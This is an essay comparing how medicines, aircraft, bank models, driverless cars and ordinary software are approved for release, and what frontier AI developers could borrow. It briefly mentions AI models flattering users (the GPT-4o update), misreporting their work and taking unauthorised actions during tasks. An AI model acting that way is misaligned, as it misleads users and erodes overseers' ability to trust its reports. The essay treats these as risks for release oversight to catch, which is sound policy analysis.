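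EU law also sets a QP's qualifications, which include a relevant degree and practical experience. National authorities can suspend a QP during disciplinary proceedings, so a QP who certifies a batch carelessly risks their career. Most QPs work for the manufacturer or under contract to it, so their independence comes from their legal status rather than from having a separate employer. A manufacturer needs a QP to keep its licence, so if it dismissed its only one for refusing a batch, it couldn't release any other batches. A company with several QPs could still take a doubtful batch to the one most willing to certify it.

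### When measurements replace the final test

Drug makers traditionally test a sample of the finished product. In *real-time release testing*, they rely instead on measurements taken during production, such as sensor readings of the active ingredient in tablets as they leave the press. For some sterile medicines, the sterilisation record replaces the sterility test.

The final test is often weaker evidence than the record of the process. A standard sterility test of a large batch uses about 20 containers. If 1% of the containers are contaminated, there is an 82% chance (0.99 to the power of 20) that the sample will include none of them and the batch will pass. The steriliser's temperature record covers the entire load. If every 1.5 minutes at a given temperature kills 90% of the hardiest spores, about one in ten billion will survive 15 minutes.

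A drug manufacturer needs the regulator's advance approval to replace end-product tests with real-time measurements, and a Qualified Person (QP) still certifies each batch. If the real-time measurements fail, the manufacturer has to investigate and can't run the end-product test instead in the hope of a better result. AI developers could adopt that rule immediately. A launch team whose model fails the agreed evaluation shouldn't be able to substitute a different evaluation.

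Real-time release is a weak precedent for automated gates in which software takes the measurements and a person still signs the release. The method works because manufacturers know how heat and time affect spore survival. Nobody has a similar formula for predicting, from measurements taken during training, how often a chatbot will flatter its users.

QPs can also certify a faulty product if the specification has a gap. In July 2018 European regulators recalled many batches of valsartan, a blood-pressure drug. A Chinese supplier had changed its manufacturing process in 2012, and the new process created NDMA, a probable carcinogen. The routine tests didn't cover NDMA, so QPs had no test result that gave them reason to refuse the batches. The European Medicines Agency initially estimated that there could be one extra case of cancer for every 5,000 patients who took the highest dose daily for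 seven years, an effect too small for any doctor to have noticed.

OpenAI's tests for the GPT-4o update had a similar gap on flattery. The valsartan signatories had qualifications and legal duties that OpenAI's testers lacked, but the faulty drug still reached patients for years. Personal responsibility makes people check that a product meets its specification, but it helps much less in finding problems the specification doesn't cover.

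### Aircraft: approving a design

An aviation regulator approves an aircraft's design by issuing a *type certificate*. The manufacturer must show that the design meets detailed rules on things such as structure, engines and controls. By convention, a failure that would probably destroy a large passenger aircraft must have an expected rate of no more than one per billion flight hours. The regulator also approves the production system, and each aircraft needs its own certificate of airworthiness.

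The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets employees of the manufacturer make some findings on its behalf. At Boeing, these authorised representatives acted for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries.

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. When that sensor failed on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the software repeatedly forced the nose down and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people, and the grounding cost Boeing billions of dollars, according to Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*.

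The most critical inquiry was the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic majority's staff wrote. In its summary, in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

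Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee found "inherent conflicts of interest" in Boeing's relationship with the FAA. The committee documented several cases in which authorised representatives did not give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In 2016 one representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately.

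Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* quotes the finding that FAA managers "undercut the authority and judgment" of their technical experts and sided with Boeing on design issues. Managers at an outside regulator can therefore overrule their experts, as Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers before the Challenger launch.

In October 2019 a panel of aviation authorities from several countries found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives. It also found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents Boeing gave the FAA. But a committee appointed by the US transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and effective. It found no sign that treating the 737 MAX as an entirely new aircraft, instead of a variant of an older one, would have made it safer.

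### What went wrong with delegation

The certification of MCAS failed in ways that an AI developer can recognise. An early safety analysis described software that could move the aircraft's horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much. Several FAA engineers said they learned of the larger figure only after the first crash, so they had in effect reviewed a different version of the software from the one Boeing released.

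The numerical standard did not help because it depended on Boeing's assumption, which federal guidelines allowed, that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. According to the committee, no rule required Boeing to share that result. A safety case for an AI model has the same weakness if it assumes, without testing, that users will notice when the model misreports its work.

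After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a repair MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA warned pilots but, despite this estimate, let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

Ending all delegation would be impractical because the people who understand a complicated product best usually work for its maker. The committee's evidence points to a narrower fault, that warnings went to the employer and no further. Anyone who checks a product on behalf of another person or body needs to report to them directly. If an AI developer's evaluators act for a board committee, their findings should reach that committee without passing through the head of research.

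The House committee took up its own recommendations within weeks (*Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup*, 2020). That December, Congress passed a reform law that gave the FAA a say in which employees may act as its representatives and set civil penalties for supervisors who interfere with their work in that role. US prosecutors charged only one individual over the aircraft's certification, a former chief technical pilot at Boeing, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

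### Bank models and the power to challenge

Banks use statistical models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate losses. Each bank approves its own models, and supervisors examine how well it does so. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replacing guidance in use since 2011.

The guidance keeps the older idea of *effective challenge*, in which objective experts analyse a model critically and get the bank to correct it. They need enough expertise to find the faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change.

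An AI developer can check its own reviewers against this definition. A reviewer who falls short on expertise, independence or standing can usually only give advice. The people who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off had the expertise but not the standing to stop it. The outsiders who oversee Anthropic have independence and standing, but many of them lack expertise in testing models.

Under the guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it, which means checking whether the model performs as expected and what its limitations are. A bank with an urgent need may start using the model earlier if it tells the people affected about the limitations and adds controls, such as a cap on use or closer monitoring. Validators examine the design and compare the model's outputs with what later happened. The guidance also recommends validating models bought from a vendor, even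 though the vendor may withhold the code and data.

The guidance says that a bank's failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", though supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. It puts the rigour of a review above where the reviewers sit in the organisation, which gives banks more freedom in how they make reviewers independent. It asks banks to define who is responsible for each activity but doesn't create a personal licence or penalty like the QP's.

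It also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", although it covers other AI models. The closest thing in banking to a rulebook for model release therefore does not cover the models compared here. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

Independent reviewers did not prevent one of the best-known model failures. In January 2012, when an investment office at JPMorgan Chase was over its risk limit, the bank's model reviewers approved a new model that cut the office's measured risk from $132 million to $66 million. A spreadsheet used with the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, as the modeller had intended. The sum is twice the average, so the error halved one of the estimates behind the risk figure. The office later lost about $6.2 billion.

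The reviewers worked separately from the traders, but they made their decision when the traders badly needed a lower number. A council should be especially suspicious of a new test or threshold introduced just when a candidate is failing the old one.

### Waymo's three tiers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published a more detailed account of its release process than any large AI laboratory. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company decides whether a new combination of software and vehicle is ready for release. Waymo employees wrote the whole paper, so it is a statement of policy and not independent evidence that people follow it.

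The company reviews each candidate against twelve criteria. Some cover performance, such as predicted collisions per million miles, obedience to traffic rules and behaviour near pedestrians. Others cover the engineering work, such as whether engineers have finished the safety analyses and dealt with known faults on time. In one test, software compares the car's response to a sudden hazard with that of a modelled human driver who is attentive and unimpaired.

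Three groups take part in the decision:

- Each method of assessment has an owner, who writes a report on the candidate and presents it.
- A steering committee of senior technical and management staff weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation.
- The Safety Board approves the release, or doesn't, and is accountable for the process.

The board also approves the targets before each evaluation cycle. New criteria usually start as background information, and the company adds them to the formal review once staff trust them. An AI developer could introduce a test of a model's manner the same way, since a rough measurement can inform a decision before it is good enough to block a release.

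No criterion automatically outranks the others, and the final judgement is qualitative because nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number. Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has blocked an entire deployment. They don't say how often this has happened or publish the targets, so an outsider can't tell how strict the board is.

The Safety Board is internal, and people from the engineering, product, operations, safety and legal departments take part at every tier. A separate team adds independence by writing and testing the safety case. Its members did not develop the methods they examine, and another internal reviewer checks their work for bias.

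### Approving an amount of driving

At Waymo an approval also covers where the cars may drive, in what conditions, how quickly the new version spreads through the fleet and how many miles it may cover. The mileage limit is worth copying because it contains the harm if the forecast is wrong. Suppose the company predicts one serious collision in 5 million miles and allows 500,000 miles:

```
forecast correct:            500,000 / 5,000,000          = 0.1 collisions
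true rate 10 times higher:   500,000 / 500,000            = 1 collision
true rate 21 times higher:   500,000 × 21 / 5,000,000     = 2.1 collisions
```

A 21-fold error is plausible, since OpenAI's forecast of one kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 was wrong by about that much. An AI developer could, for example, approve the first million agent tasks and require a new decision before the next ten million. A staged rollout limits the share of users who get the model, but a small share of a large service can still produce a very large number of tasks.

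After a release, Waymo checks whether the cars perform as the approval assumed, a practice it also described in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). The review has still missed some problems. In December 2025 Waymo issued a software recall after its cars drove past stopped school buses, although obeying traffic rules is one of the twelve criteria.

US federal law doesn't require a regulator to approve a new car before sale, but California requires permits for driverless services. The state suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. California said the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. The state's regulators could stop the service without first proving which part of the software was at fault.

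Driverless-car developers still have no agreed standard for showing that a company is ready, as Waymo (2025) acknowledges. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, also found that participants could produce more test evidence but had no generally effective way to decide when they had enough.

### The evidence against approval boards

Software companies have more data on release approvals than any of these fields, and much of it is unfavourable to them. Many companies use a *change advisory board*, a group outside the development team that approves changes before they go live. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), from a research programme now at Google Cloud, examined whether such approvals help.

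Almost 1,000 people answered that year's survey. DORA recruited them through mailing lists, social media and its own contacts, and asked them to pass the survey on. It sorted respondents into four groups, from low to elite, using four measures: how often their organisation released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly the service recovered from a failure, and what share of changes caused a failure.

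DORA found that people whose organisations required approval from an outside board or senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the low-performing group. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. People who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the elite group.

DORA suggests that slow approvals lead teams to save up changes and release them in larger batches, which are riskier. If each change has an independent 2% chance of a serious fault, a release with 20 changes has a 33% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰), and engineers then have 20 possible causes to check. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update suggests that AI developers face this danger too. A council that meets once a month will tend to receive several changes combined in one release.

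### What a survey can't establish

The finding on speed follows partly from how DORA measures performance. Two of its four indicators are how often an organisation releases and how long a change takes. An approval board lengthens the process almost by definition, so it can push an organisation towards the low-performing group without causing any extra failures. The finding on failed changes is more informative, but it shows only a lack of evidence that boards help.

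The survey collected all its answers in one period and its statistical model relies on correlations, so it can't show whether having a board leads to more failures or whether organisations create boards after many failures. Old, tangled software could also explain both. DORA controlled for industry and for large companies, but the survey can't rule out every such cause. The link between approvals and delivery performance also met a looser significance threshold (p < 0.05) than most links in the model (p < 0.001).

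The report also says that earlier research found heavy approvals "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means that heavier approvals went with fewer failures. This is probably a slip, because the surrounding text argues the opposite and the 2018 book *Accelerate*, as quoted by Kosli, reports no correlation.

*Implementing technology change*, a report by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, analysed records of more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. The firms' approval boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none all year.

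| Type of change | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|
| All changes | 1.6% |
| Major changes, which usually get more scrutiny | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes, which skip some checks | 1.5% |

The FCA's figures do not show whether the extra scrutiny of major changes prevented failures. Major changes failed more often than others, at 3.8%, but firms call a change major because it is complicated, so it would probably fail more often anyway. If 6% would have failed without review, the reviews prevented more than a third of the failures; if 3.8% would have, they prevented none. Emergency changes may look safe partly because staff did not record a new incident when one was already open.

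The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents, as did firms that released small changes often. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a strong correlation between effective change management and reliable services, but no benefit from sending every change to a board. These results are correlations too, but they suggest that how a firm reviews its changes matters more than whether a board sees them all.

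DORA's headline finding counts against approval boards, but its advice still gives them a role. *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automated tests to catch faults early. It would keep the board for decisions that involve a business trade-off, such as the choice between an earlier launch and a lower risk. Releasing a frontier model involves that kind of trade-off, but most prompt edits do not.

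The evidence therefore counts strongly against a council that reads summaries of every routine change, but it is much less relevant to one that tests a few dangerous candidates. In ordinary software, a failure usually shows up within hours and engineers can reverse it, so fast repair can compensate for missed faults. Fast repair would not help once instructions for a biological weapon had spread, because nobody can reverse that.

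### What AI developers could copy now

Medicines and aircraft have agreed standards, measurable failure rates, and external regulators. General-purpose AI models mostly lack the first two. Outside authorities exist, but the dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how little two sides can settle when an authority acts without a shared standard.

Measuring safety requires a unit of exposure and a baseline for comparison. The unit is the flight hour in aviation and the mile in driving. About 1.25 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a company needs roughly 240 million miles without a death (3 divided by the rate) to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier. That target is demanding but clear, whereas a conversation with an AI model is a poor unit, because one may be a request for a recipe and another an hour of work on a company's servers.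 There is also no baseline, because no one knows how often a human adviser would have given the same harmful answer.

AI companies could adopt named personal responsibility today, but they would need to limit it, because a signatory who had to answer for every unforeseen fault would refuse every release or decline the job. In pharmaceuticals, a Qualified Person (QP) mainly answers for whether a batch met the known requirements. The person who signs for an AI model's release could similarly answer for specific statements, such as that the tests covered the final version and that the file includes every objection. They could then be dismissed for a false statement, but not for an undiscovered fault in the model. A company can write this into a contract, but only the law could create something like the QP's licence.

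Developers can also make the reviewers independent of the launch team without new scientific research. The 737 MAX shows that a separate title isn't enough if the reviewers report to the people they are checking. Under the bank guidance, reviewers also need the standing to change the result.

A record of reasons is just as feasible, and would be more useful if it contained predictions. For example, the council could write that it expects fewer than one unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks and will compare this forecast with real use after 30 days. After ten releases, the developer would know whether its forecasts tend to be too optimistic. Waymo similarly compares its forecasts with later driving, and AI developers could use such comparisons to collect the failure data they lack.

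Other features of release in these industries can't be applied to AI models yet. A person can't certify that a chatbot conforms to its specification until the specification is precise enough to test. Replacing final tests with measurements taken during training requires knowing which measurements predict harm. Setting an acceptable failure rate requires a way to count failures and public agreement on how many are tolerable. Narrow products are closer to meeting these conditions, as the approved change plans for medical devices show, and a customer-service model with explicit rules could probably meet them sooner than a general-purpose assistant.

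Even with better measurement, releasing an AI model would differ from releasing a batch of medicine. A factory makes thousands of batches of one approved medicine, so most of its release decisions are about whether a batch matches the approved product. Copies of an AI model are identical, so the developer's hard decisions are about what has changed in a new model. A frontier release is therefore closer to the approval of a new drug or aircraft than to a QP's signature on a batch, but the developer usually makes that decision itself.

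### The fields side by side

| Field | What someone approves | Who decides | Standard | Personal risk and independence | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines in the EU | Each batch of an authorised medicine | A Qualified Person | The marketing authorisation and manufacturing rules | Can lose the right to certify; usually works for the manufacturer | Valsartan: the tests did not look for a carcinogen |
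| US passenger aircraft | A design, then its production and each aircraft | The FAA, with some findings by the manufacturer's staff | Detailed public rules, with numerical targets for some failures | Legal duties, but the maker pays the staff who act for the FAA | 737 MAX: 346 deaths |
| US bank models | A model for a stated use | The bank | Principles that supervisors don't enforce directly | No personal licence; reviewers need independence and standing | JPMorgan Chase: a faulty risk model and a $6.2 billion loss |
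| Waymo's driverless cars | A version, with its places, conditions and mileage | An internal Safety Board | Twelve criteria, with targets that Waymo sets beforehand and mostly keeps private | No published personal penalty; a separate team writes the safety case | Cars drove past stopped school buses |
| Ordinary software | A change to a running service | A colleague, a manager or a board | Each company's own tests and rules | Usually no personal licence; boards sit outside the development team | Major changes at British financial firms caused incidents 3.8% of the time |
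| Frontier AI laboratories | A new model, and some changes to its tools, safeguards or instructions | Company leaders, with a board committee or outside trust able to intervene in some cases | Mostly the company's own thresholds for severe risks | Some named officers, but no professional licence; most reviewers work for the developer | GPT-4o: OpenAI withdrew a flattering update within days |
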